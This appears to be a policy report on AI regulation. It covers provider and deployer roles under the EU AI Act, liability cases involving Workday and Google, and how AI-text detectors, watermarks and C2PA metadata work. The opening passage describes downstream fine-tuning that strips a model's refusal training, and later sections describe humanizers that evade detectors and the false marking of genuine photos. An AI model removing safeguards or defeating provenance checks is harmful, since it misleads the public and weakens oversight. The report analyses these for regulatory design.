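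Some of the most worrying modifications take little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a modifier can increase risk either by improving a model or by undoing its safety features. If the original developer trained a model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, another company could override that training. The one-third test would normally miss this, although the Commission's underlying criterion, whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk, might catch it.

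Williams and colleagues suggest criteria for limiting any direct rules to the modifiers most likely to raise risks to an unacceptable level. The obvious candidates are cost, compute, the type of change and the data.

Cost and compute are the easiest measures to check, because a company has invoices and records of chip use. A cost threshold exempts individuals and small firms, as the $10 million figure in Senate Bill 1047 would have done, but the same money buys more training each year. A compute threshold avoids that problem, but neither measure detects an important change that takes little money or compute. Neither counts scaffolding, the software and tools around a model, which can make it more capable without any training.

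The type of change and the training data are more closely tied to a modified model's danger than compute is. A rule could cover any modification that removes safeguards, or any training on detailed material about dangerous pathogens, regardless of compute. But both are easier to disguise than compute. A company can describe removing safeguards as customization, and a laboratory may need the pathogen data to develop a vaccine. A regulator would also have to inspect the data or the finished model, which takes far more work than reading a compute log.

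The main argument for a high compute threshold is that it spares people who pose little risk. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The Commission presents the one-third rule as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork. Few of these developers would have the staff to write a copyright policy, and no regulator could read 80,000 sets of documents.

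This is a good argument against counting all fine-tuning, but it does not show that the line should be at one third. If most fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, a line at 15 percent would exempt nearly all the same people. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning a 10^26 FLOP model with more than 15 percent of its original compute would cost more than $15 million, which only large organizations could afford. The choice between 15 and 33 percent therefore affects a small number of well-funded companies, for whom the extra documentation would be a minor expense.

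Williams and colleagues think rules on the original developers will be necessary, such as requirements to make safeguards harder to remove or to limit how customers may fine-tune. For modifiers, they would start with voluntary guidance and add binding rules if modifiers could still raise risks too far. Rules on developers put the work on the companies that know the model best, but those companies cannot foresee every use and may respond by forbidding harmless ones. They also lose control of a model once they publish its parameters, as Moonshot did with Kimi. For those models, only a rule on the modifier can address the removal of safeguards. The rule would have to define a safeguard precisely enough that a clinic could legally train a model to stop refusing ordinary medical questions.

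## Deciding who answers for a system: developer or deployer

A clinic that trains a model to answer medical questions may take on a different legal role, because certain changes to a system turn a deployer into a provider under the EU AI Act. For high-risk systems, both the clinic and its supplier would prefer the other to be the provider.

### What each role has to do

Colorado's repealed 2024 act also split the work between two roles, and it remains the clearest American comparison.

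| Law | Provider or developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manages risks and data quality, writes technical documentation, runs a quality management system, assesses conformity before launch, corrects faults | Follows the provider's instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it, keeps its logs, informs the people it affects |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Takes reasonable care against discrimination, gives deployers documentation, reports known risks of discrimination to the attorney general | Takes reasonable care, assesses the system's impact every year, notifies people, gives reasons for a refusal, offers an appeal |

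In the EU, the employer may also have to explain to rejected job applicants what part the system played in the decision, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22*.

The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for providers and deployers, so a company that avoids becoming a provider mainly saves work, including the quality management system that deployers do not need. Colorado's 2026 replacement law makes the business that uses the tool responsible for notices, explanations and human review. A company that screens applicants for its clients might therefore prefer to be the deployer in Europe and the developer in Colorado.

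### Three ways to become a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer, reseller or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, the Commission's online text with the 2026 amendments). The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system.

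**Name or trademark.** A deployer avoids this trigger by keeping the vendor's brand on the product. A vendor can also sell unbranded software for customers to put their own names on. If 200 employers each put their logo on the same hiring tool, the law may treat all 200 as providers, though none of them built it. If each had to set up a quality management system at CEPS's lowest figure of €193,000, together they would spend €38.6 million, when the vendor could have set up one system.

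When the only change is the name on the system, Article 25 lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract. The other two triggers have no such exception. Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) explains that roles otherwise follow the facts, not the contract. The exception is sensible, since a new logo doesn't change how the system works. However, Article 25 does not expressly require the company that accepts the duties to have the staff or documents to carry them out.

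The Act defines a **substantial modification** as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Arguing that a system was only prompted, not fine-tuned, is a weaker defense here than under the one-third compute rule for models, because the definition does not mention any technique. An employer who tells a résumé screener to mark down employment gaps may change who gets rejected as much as retraining would.

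The provider can partly control this trigger through its original assessment. If that assessment covers customers retraining the system on their own records, the retraining is not a substantial modification and the provider keeps its duties. Customers are more likely to take on those duties if they make changes the provider did not plan for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

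The rules still leave a gap for the general-purpose models on which systems are built. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that when fine-tuning is too slight to create a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the change complies. The model's documentation may then describe a version the customer no longer uses.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider specifies, including in instructions and sales material. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants probably changes that purpose and becomes a provider. The employer can make the new use harder to prove by not writing it down and claiming that recruiters were only experimenting, but this does not change what the recruiters did.

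A provider can avoid duties by defining its system's intended use narrowly. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help a new provider that turns its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. The amendment therefore gives providers more reason to put this restriction in their terms of service.

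The exemption is fair to the maker of a spelling checker, which cannot test its product for every hospital and bank. It is less fair when a vendor's terms forbid use in hiring but its website carries a recruiter's endorsement. Since sales material helps define the intended purpose, an authority could treat that vendor as the provider of a hiring system from the start. If the vendor's marketing is consistent with its terms, an employer that uses the product for hiring takes on a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to meet them. Even when the original provider has a duty to help, it can protect its trade secrets.

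### Retraining a system, or only paying for an advertisement

The European Commission gives examples of both roles in its July guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50. A company that modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The first provider remains responsible for the original. A firm that builds an image generator on someone else's must therefore ensure that its own version marks its output.

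A company that commissions an advertisement from an agency, and doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. This gives advertisers some reason not to ask about AI, but the agency still has to label any deepfake it makes. An advertiser who asks for a synthetic version of a famous singer has made a decision about AI and may become a deployer too.

A company cannot avoid being the deployer by hiring freelancers to operate a system under its responsibility and control. Its employees are not separate deployers. A company is the deployer if it has authority over how and why the system is used, even if it has no technical control over it.

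### Workday and the employers who use its software

Anti-discrimination law in the United States mainly regulates employers, so a vendor of hiring software can argue that its customers make the decisions. Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he is suing Workday instead of those companies. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin in California let the main claims proceed. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates.

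The court did not extend this to every supplier of office software. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the judge distinguished Workday from simple tools because its software allegedly rejects some candidates and recommends others. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the court contrasting Workday's product with software "simply implementing in a rote way" the employer's criteria.

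The judge also gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who do not know. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor is only a supplier, the applicants may have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent lets the applicants sue the vendor.

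In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted preliminary certification of the age claim, allowing Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring claims of this type (HR Dive, 2026). Workday denies discriminating and says its products focus on human decision-making.

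Workday then argued that under California law it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the court rejected this argument on 22 June and held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. Claims by applicants outside California can also proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs the screening from its headquarters in the state. The court struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. The June order concerns what the plaintiffs may argue, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

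If the distinction between rote software and participation survives, vendors will have reason to make their products look rote. A vendor could add a settings page where employers can set the weight of every criterion, with the vendor's preferred values already filled in. If 95 of 100 customers accept the defaults, the vendor's judgment still decides most of the rejections. A court would need records of customers' settings to see this.

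### Whether Google speaks in its AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above its search results. In *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, a Munich court had to decide whose statements they are, in preliminary proceedings brought by two related publishing companies. When users typed the name of the first company's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam". The Overview then confirmed that there were signs of dubious practices and described "subscription traps", but it had confused the publishers with other firms.

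Google argued that it only displays other people's information, so it should have to act only when someone tells it about an obvious violation. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) rejects the argument because the AI Overview had its own wording and structure, gave advice, and made a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the statements to Google as the provider of the AI. It added that Google was also the provider as the AI Act defines the term, although the Act did not govern the claim. It prohibited most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

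The court's most persuasive reason is that if Google had to act only on obvious errors, the publishers would have had no remedy for an error that took some checking to find. They could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false connection. Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

Four days later a Berlin court reached the opposite result in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its scents. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) treats Google as merely providing the technical means for presenting other people's content. Google does not sell perfume, and trademark liability depends on whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication.

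The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach, warning that holding the operator liable for every generated answer could lead it to remove too much. It finds support in the EU code of practice on AI-generated content, but that support is thin because the code covers marks and labels, not liability for false statements. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) offers a better way to reconcile the rulings: the Berlin answers stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, while the Munich answer added new claims.

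On that reading, Google could keep the lighter role by making Overviews quote their sources more closely. The law should favor that change of category, because a summary that adds nothing to its sources is less likely to make up a scam.

### Controllers, processors and a school

European data protection law has distinguished a similar pair of roles for decades. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the GDPR, a processor that starts to decide the purposes counts as a controller for that processing, regardless of its title in the contract.

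A pupil in Austria asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held, and Microsoft referred the request to the school, which could not supply much of the answer. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on the pupil's behalf, and in October 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had violated the pupil's right of access. It did not accept that the school alone was responsible. Microsoft had the information and used some of it for its own purposes, while the school had little practical power over the product.

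The GDPR also allows joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, but a person can exercise their rights against either one, regardless of the agreement. The pupil would then not need to know how the two organizations divided their work.

### One accountable party or several

Article 25 is meant to give each high-risk system one provider. Regulators then know whom to ask for the documents, and the provider cannot assume that somebody else has run the tests. Suppose a bias test costs €30,000 and prevents expected losses of €50,000. If a vendor and an employer would split the losses equally, each would avoid only €25,000 in losses by paying for the test, so neither would run it alone. A single party responsible for all the losses would come out €20,000 ahead by running it. The vendor and employer could share the cost, but only if they talk to each other and can check that the test was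 run.

Neither the developer nor the deployer of an AI system has all the information about it. The developer knows what data it trained on and where the system failed in testing, while the deployer knows which people the system affects and what happened to them afterwards. Usually only the developer can retrain the system to fix a fault, but the deployer can switch it off within hours. Making the developer solely responsible would weaken the deployer's reason to watch for mistakes, and making the deployer solely responsible would leave hospitals and schools answering for software they cannot inspect.

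A reasonable compromise is to give each duty to the party that can carry it out and let the injured person claim against either. The companies can then divide the cost between themselves. This is expensive for a small deployer that has to pay first and then pursue a large vendor, so the deployer would need a right to the vendor's records. The agency ruling in the Workday case is a step toward this compromise because it adds a defendant without releasing the employers. Article 25 fits it less well when the original provider can give up responsibility and keep its documents.

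### A hospital's triage assistant

Suppose a software vendor uses a model maker's general-purpose model to build an assistant that drafts discharge letters. The vendor's terms clearly forbid turning the assistant into a high-risk system. An integrator, a firm that connects software to a customer's existing systems, installs the assistant at a hospital, where doctors check every letter.

After the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the hospital asks for one more function. The integrator designs an added instruction and sells it to the hospital. It makes the assistant rank arriving emergency patients from 1 to 5 by urgency, based on their notes. Nobody retrains the model, but emergency triage is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

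| Party | Before the new instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose model | The same, and still has to inform companies that build on the model |
| Software vendor | Provider of a system that is not high-risk | No longer the provider of this version, and may refuse to help |
| Integrator | Installer, with no provider's duties | Provider of a high-risk system |
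| Hospital | Deployer with few duties | Deployer of a high-risk system, with oversight, monitoring and log-keeping |

The integrator takes on the provider's role and its costs even if it changed only a prompt, because the new purpose triggers the role. (The triage function may also be a medical device, which has its own rules.) The integrator could argue that it merely carried out the hospital's instructions. If the hospital wrote the specification and controlled the work, the hospital may be the provider as well as the deployer. The integrator would call the function the hospital's project, and the hospital would call it a product it bought. A contract can record who decided what, but it cannot settle the matter if the facts were different.

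Suppose the assistant ranks a patient with an unusual heart attack as a 4 because it tends to drop symptoms that the notes mention only once. The vendor may have seen this tendency in testing, when it made little difference because doctors checked the letters. The integrator needs that information for its risk assessment, but the vendor's prohibition lets the vendor refuse to share it.

The integrator can also point to another paragraph of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI system integrated into it to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The exemption for vendors that forbid high-risk use appears only in the paragraph on the original provider's duty to help. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to supply a triage system, and the text does not clearly settle who is right. The hospital should therefore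 get the vendor's written consent and test results before anyone adds the instruction. If the vendor refuses, the hospital would do better to buy a system designed and tested for triage.

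## Proving which side of the boundary a case falls on

If the hospital and the integrator each call the other the provider, their emails and the written specification will probably show who designed the triage function. But an authority cannot tell from a published article who drafted it, or from a rejection letter whether anybody read the application. Without other proof, it has to take the word of the person who benefits from the answer.

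### Detectors on purely human and purely machine text

An AI text detector is usually a language model fine-tuned on documents of known origin. It scores each new text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags less human writing but misses more machine text.

The best detectors rarely flag wholly human text as AI-generated. The maker of Pangram, a commercial detector, reports one such mistake per 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder, and outside tests have found similarly low rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found that version 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 documents they trusted to be human-written.

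General chatbots now detect machine-written text about as well as Pangram. In the same tests, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the human documents. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and would cost $376 at Pangram's list price. In May 2026 critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. Desai and colleagues think this method would have been reasonable a few months later.

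An editor who pastes an anonymous review into a chatbot to check for AI use may unintentionally expose the reviewer's identity. Using only the text, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference.

Writers who want to hide machine text have better chances than these figures suggest. When models imitated a particular author's style, the June 2026 versions of Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, missed about 10 percent of the passages, according to Epoch AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4 percent of AI-written abstracts after one "humanizer", a program that rewords text to get past detectors, had been applied. Pangram's maker says that version 4 catches nearly 99 percent of humanized text, but that figure comes from the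 company's own benchmark.

### Detectors on mixed text

Most of the rules in this report concern partly human texts, on which detectors' error rates are far higher. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran 12 detectors on the results. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, tested Pangram 4 on student essays that a model had corrected or rewritten. The table shows how often detectors flagged the human-written texts after each kind of editing.

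| What AI did to the human text | Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (abstracts from 2013–2015) | Karr and colleagues | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% |
| Extremely minor polish by a small 2023 model | Saha and Feizi | Pangram 43%, GPTZero 65% |
| Minor corrections to essays | Rajendhran and colleagues | Pangram 55% |
| Rewriting for better prose (same abstracts) | Karr and colleagues | Pangram 64%, GPTZero 38% |
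| Rewriting essays but keeping the content | Rajendhran and colleagues | Pangram 94% |

The table's rows cover different texts and detector versions, so small differences between them mean little. Whether a flag is a mistake also depends on which rule applies. Under Amazon's definition, every edited text in the table is AI-assisted, and the author doesn't have to declare it. The EU guidelines exempt the minor corrections from marking, but probably not all of the rewriting.

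Suppose a journal lets authors polish their English with AI but forbids machine-written abstracts. Of the 1,000 abstracts it receives, 600 had no help from AI, 300 had permitted polishing and 100 came entirely from a model. At the rates Karr and colleagues measured on the older papers, Pangram would flag none of the unassisted abstracts, 193 of the polished ones (64.4 percent) and 97 of the generated ones. Two thirds of those 290 flags would fall on authors who followed the rules. If half of the authors who broke the rules used a humanizer, Pangram would catch about 51 of the 100, and about four in five flags would be wrong. If all 1,000 authors had only polished their abstracts, it would flag 644.

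The obvious remedy is a detector with a third category for polished text. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) introduced one after its two-way detector flagged between 17 and 42 percent of polished peer reviews, even at a threshold meant to wrongly flag only five in 100,000 human texts. On the harder of two sets of reviews, the text version of the three-way detector labelled 97.9 percent of machine-written reviews AI-generated, but only 2.3 percent of polished ones. In the journal example, those rates would produce 98 correct flags and seven wrong ones.

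These results may not carry over to ordinary writing. When Huang and colleagues ran the three-way detector on recent scientific papers, it classed at most 1.1 percent of passages as polished in any month, but up to 31.1 percent as generated. They suggest that authors now use AI for much more than polishing. But the detector learned to recognize polishing from a single prompt, so it may also misclassify the work of authors who polish in several rounds or translate their drafts. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how the papers were written. In their public demonstration, Huang and colleagues merge the polished class with the human one and report only generated text.

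Commercial AI detectors give very different results on LLM-polished text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram classified 74.7 percent of polished reviews as human, while GPTZero classified only 10.5 percent that way. The outcome for a reviewer would therefore depend on which detector the conference used.

An institution can reduce wrongful accusations by acting only on a detector's strongest label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's "AI" label was rarely wrong on essays written before ChatGPT, but that counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts as well raised the error rate about tenfold. However, acting only on the strongest label leaves many heavily edited texts unexamined.

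### Measuring how much the machine changed

Some detectors estimate how much a model has edited a text instead of sorting texts into classes. For *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had models edit human texts in hundreds of ways and measured how far each result had moved from its original. They then trained a detector to predict that distance from the edited text alone. When used to sort texts into human, edited and generated, it was 90 percent accurate. Three of the four researchers worked for the company that makes Pangram.

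EditLens scored "Fix any mistakes" lowest among the standard commands in the writing tool Grammarly, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" highest. This matches the EU's examples fairly well, since grammar correction needs no mark but a summary needs one.

In an outside test, EditLens separated human from edited text better than it separated edited from generated text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured how often a detector ranks a random pair of texts correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better version of EditLens scored 0.97 on the first boundary and 0.85 on the second. A much simpler program that used 14 measures, such as variety of vocabulary, scored 0.80 and 0.98. Generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and spreads its words more evenly, while machine editing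 barely increases the variety and makes the spread less even. A rule that covers any use of AI therefore needs a different detector from one that covers only generated text, and a rule with three categories needs both.

A single score for the amount of editing also fails to separate light editing throughout a text from heavy rewriting of a small part, a distinction that lawyers care about. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of words that AI changed (Q) and how heavily it changed them (M), then multiplies the two to get an overall score, S = QM. If one tool lightly smooths 80 percent of a 900-word article, with an intensity of 0.1, and another replaces 10 percent of it, with an intensity of 0.8, both versions score 0.08. But the 90 words replaced in the second version might include the paragraph that accuses a councillor of fraud.

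The amount of AI editing does not determine how easily the editing can be detected. For the OpAI-Bench test set, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise human documents in eight steps, from 15 percent of the sentences to all of them. When Claude Haiku classified essays sentence by sentence, it was correct on 91 percent of sentences in the untouched version, 63 percent when AI had edited half of them, and 75 percent when AI had edited three quarters. Accuracy was lowest at a step where the editing model had also shortened its sentences.

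Every detector also applies its own definition of AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues could not score Pangram on AI-edited documents because their benchmarks count any text that has passed through a model as AI-generated, even where the model changed about 2 percent of the words, while Pangram applies its label only above a certain amount of editing. A contract that defines AI-generated text as whatever a named detector flags therefore adopts the vendor's definition. Epoch AI points out that vendors can update their detectors without notice, which could change what the contract covers.

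### Who had the ideas

In August 2026 Pangram labeled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, argued that what matters is whether an op-ed reflects the author's own argument. Rajendhran and colleagues note that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs.

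Their detector, IdeaLens, addresses Gigot's question more directly. It reduces a document to an outline of its claims and events, then predicts from the outline whether a person or a model devised them. It flagged 95 percent of articles that models wrote from only a topic. It flagged 7 percent of those that models wrote from a full human outline, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92 percent. The researchers also asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories in their own words from AI-made outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of these stories, and Pangram flagged 8 percent.

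A rule would need this kind of test to cover an article that AI outlines and a reporter writes. But IdeaLens missed about a third of the stories, so its result can only be a reason to look further. Rajendhran and colleagues say the same of their result for the op-ed, whose ideas IdeaLens scored as 98 percent likely to have come from AI.

A few rules already depend on who contributed the ideas. Since July 2026 the *European Journal of International Law* has required that the named authors' intellectual contribution "clearly outweighs" that of generative AI. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Generating the New World* (2026), Akira Kato doubts that editors can apply this, because scholars already struggle to say when a human research assistant has earned co-authorship. A detector does not help much, because the probability that the ideas came from AI doesn't measure AI's share of them.

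### Watermarks and signed metadata

A tool can mark its own output, which avoids guessing from style. Text watermarks commonly do this by using a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then favoring one half. If 70 percent of the words come from the favored half, someone with the key will count about 140 favored words in a 200-word text, where chance would give about 100. The standard deviation is about seven words, so the excess is about 5.7 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by accident.

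By the same arithmetic, a watermark cannot prove light assistance. If the tool replaced only 20 of a writer's 200 words, the expected count is 104, which is well within chance. With a tenth of the words replaced, the text would have to be about 10,000 words long for the excess to reach four standard deviations. If an author starts from a 200-word machine draft and replaces half of the words by hand, the excess falls to 2.8 standard deviations, too little for a confident accusation. The EU's exemption for standard editing therefore removes the duty to mark text in the cases where a watermark would work worst.

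C2PA, the leading standard for signed metadata, adds a record to a file showing who created it, which tools they used and what they changed. A cryptographic signature makes any later changes to the record detectable. In principle, the record could show that a photographer's software removed a power line and did nothing else. But most social media platforms strip the metadata on upload, and screenshots don't include it.

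According to AI Central, a Microsoft report from February 2026 concluded that no single method can reliably tell AI-generated from authentic media at scale. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, which gives the conclusion some weight. The report also describes attacks that reverse the signal. For example, a politician's staff might run a genuine but embarrassing photograph through an AI tool that adds a mark, then cite the mark as proof of forgery. AI Central also reports that a separate audit of 50 generators found invisible watermarks in only eight.

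That audit came before the EU's marking duties began, and more generators probably mark their output now. A missing mark will still prove little, because the file may come from a person, a tool that made only exempt corrections, a model the rules don't cover, or a platform that removed the mark. A mark that is present is better evidence, at least of which tool somebody used, but it does not show who reviewed the result.

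### Asking the people involved

Self-report is easy to collect, and only the writer knows exactly how the text was produced. The declaration that Huang and colleagues attached to their paper shows how much detail a willing author can give. They wrote the first draft of most of the main text and had Claude models polish it. The models drafted most of the appendix and translated some passages that the team had written in Chinese. Amazon's rule would class the main text as assisted and the appendix and translations as generated. A yes-or-no question about AI would have missed these details, so a form should ask what the tool did, such as outlining, drafting, rewriting, translating or correcting.

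Most major international law journals now require authors to disclose AI use beyond minimal uses such as language checking, but many authors have reasons to say less. Kato warns of a "transparency dilemma", in which honest disclosure reduces trust in the author. An author who stays silent keeps that trust unless somebody finds out. Detectors can make this worse, because in tests by Karr and colleagues they flagged honestly polished text far more often than machine text that had gone through a humanizer.

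Detectors are more useful for estimating how many authors don't disclose AI use than for accusing any one of them. In a sample of mathematics papers from August 2026, Huang and colleagues flagged 23.1 percent of prose passages and 17.6 percent of proofs, at a threshold that would wrongly flag about one human passage in 10,000. Suppose a journal runs such a detector on 10,000 papers and flags 2,000, but only 100 of the flagged papers declare any AI use. Errors on wholly human text would explain about one flag, so some 1,900 papers involved undeclared AI use. If the journal exempts language editing, however, an unknown number of those 1,900 had nothing to declare.

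A sworn statement, such as the one on the US copyright form, adds a penalty for lying. It doesn't make a lie more likely to be discovered, and it rarely catches people who misunderstand the question. Someone who rewrote every sentence of a machine draft may sincerely swear that the text is not AI-generated. A sworn statement works better when the signer has to give a checkable fact, such as the date of the first draft or the name of the editor who approved the text.

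### Drafts, logs and inspection

Karr and colleagues recommend that universities treat a detector's score as weak evidence and look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation. Most word processors already have version histories, and keeping them takes almost no effort. They show when text appeared and whether it was added a word at a time or in one block of 800 words.

A record is most useful when it preserves the text before and after each step. *Style as a Confound* (2026) draws on the archive of a professional editing service that keeps such pairs. Company policy lets its editors use AI only to fix mechanical errors, such as subject-verb agreement, and not to rewrite text. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the median length changed by only 6.5 words, although the editors had made a median of 196 edits. A client accused of using AI could produce the pair to show what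 the service had changed.

California's Senate Bill 524, enacted in 2025, requires police departments that use AI to draft a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. A defense lawyer can then compare the two. If the AI wrote that a suspect "reached for his waistband" and the officer changed it to "raised his hands", the correction is strong evidence that the officer read the draft. If an officer signed 200 reports in a row without changing a word, the department has reason to suspect token review.

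A draft may also be unchanged because it was accurate, so comparing it with the final version cannot show whether anyone read it carefully or at all. The first draft also doesn't show what the system left out, unless the department keeps the recording the system worked from. Logs can miss whole stages of the work too. The edit histories of the 17 computer scientists who wrote from AI outlines would have shown only human typing, as would the history of someone who copied a chatbot's answer by hand from a phone.

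The best records for this purpose come from someone with no stake in the result, or accumulate automatically before a dispute begins. A tool provider's server log is harder to alter than a reporter's notes. But such logs reveal unfinished thoughts, sources and clients' secrets, so rule drafters should limit how long companies keep them and who may request them.

Inspection fills some of the gaps, though the state's audit of New York City's hiring law showed that the results depend heavily on who inspects and how thoroughly. An inspector can also test human review directly. A publisher could plant one false claim in each of 20 machine-written drafts and count how many the editor catches. An editor who catches 18 is reviewing the drafts and one who catches two is not, regardless of how many minutes the log records. The test takes perhaps a day to prepare, and the publisher has to remove the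 planted errors before publishing the drafts.

The table lists the proof that suits each trigger. Detectors appear only once because they can be used only for rules about who wrote a text.

| Trigger | Proof it needs | Cost | How people fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the first version of a text | Dated drafts and version history, with a detector to choose which cases to check | Histories are nearly free; detectors cost $27 to $376 per 1,000 documents | Typing out a machine draft by hand |
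| How far AI changed a text | The versions before and after, or the tool's log | Storage, and some loss of privacy | Splitting one rewrite into many small edits |
| Whether a picture or recording could deceive | The work as the public saw it; a watermark or signed metadata for its origin | Low for each work, but editors may disagree | Stripping the mark, or adding one to a genuine photograph |
| Whether a person reviewed a text | The editor's corrections, a named editor, and planted errors | The time that a real review takes, plus occasional tests | Changing a few commas in each text |
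| How much of a work a person authored | A recording of the process or layered files, with a signed statement | Low for the artist, higher for the examiner | Starting the recording after the machine has finished |
| Whether a studio's draft came from a machine | The studio's files and tool logs, which an arbitrator can demand | Legal fees, and months of delay | Having an executive retype the draft |
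| Whether a person or a system decided | A judgment recorded before the score appears, and the rate at which reviewers overrule it | A few minutes per case | Looking at the score on another screen, or overruling a few cases that don't matter |
| Whether a modified model is new | Records of chip use, invoices and training logs | Low, since the company already has them | Spreading the training over several releases or companies |
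| Who is the developer and who the deployer | The specification, change log and customers' settings, read against the contract | Low until there is a dispute | Leaving the real use out of every document |

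## Testing a draft definition and repairing it

An author who types out a machine draft by hand, or an editor who changes a few commas in each text, uses a weakness that somebody could have found while the rule was still a draft. The search is easier in a fixed order:

1. State the harm that the rule should prevent.
2. Choose a trigger as close to that harm as a regulator can observe.
3. List the cheapest ways round the trigger.
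4. Estimate how much each of them would save.
5. Choose a repair for those that pay.
6. Test the repaired text in the same way.

The example in this section is a clause that many people would write first: "AI-generated content must be labelled unless AI only assisted."

### The harm and the trigger

The clause gives no reason for the label. Readers may want to know whether a person wrote a text, or they may need protection from claims that nobody checked. Suppose the lawmaker is worried about unchecked claims on health, money and public affairs.

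One way to check a trigger is to invent cases and compare them. Suppose two clinics publish the same wrong dose of a children's painkiller. A model wrote the first clinic's page, while a nurse wrote the second clinic's page from memory and a model polished it. The clause requires a label only on the first page, although both are equally dangerous. At a third clinic, a pharmacist checks every line of a model-written page. That page also needs a label, though it is probably the safest of the three.

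Wang and colleagues recommend that rules target uses and impacts and rely on technical proxies sparingly. Lawmakers like technical properties because they are easy to define and measure, but these properties are often poor indicators of harm. Whether a text is "AI-generated" is a poor indicator of harm and is also hard to measure, because detectors are unreliable on text that mixes human and AI writing.

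A lack of fact-checking is a closer trigger. Used alone, it would also cover careless human writing, so every newspaper and blogger would have to be ready to prove that they had checked their articles. Keeping a reference to software limits the rule to text that a publisher can produce in large volumes. The second draft reads: "A publisher must label text about health, money or public affairs if software composed any of its sentences and nobody checked its factual claims."

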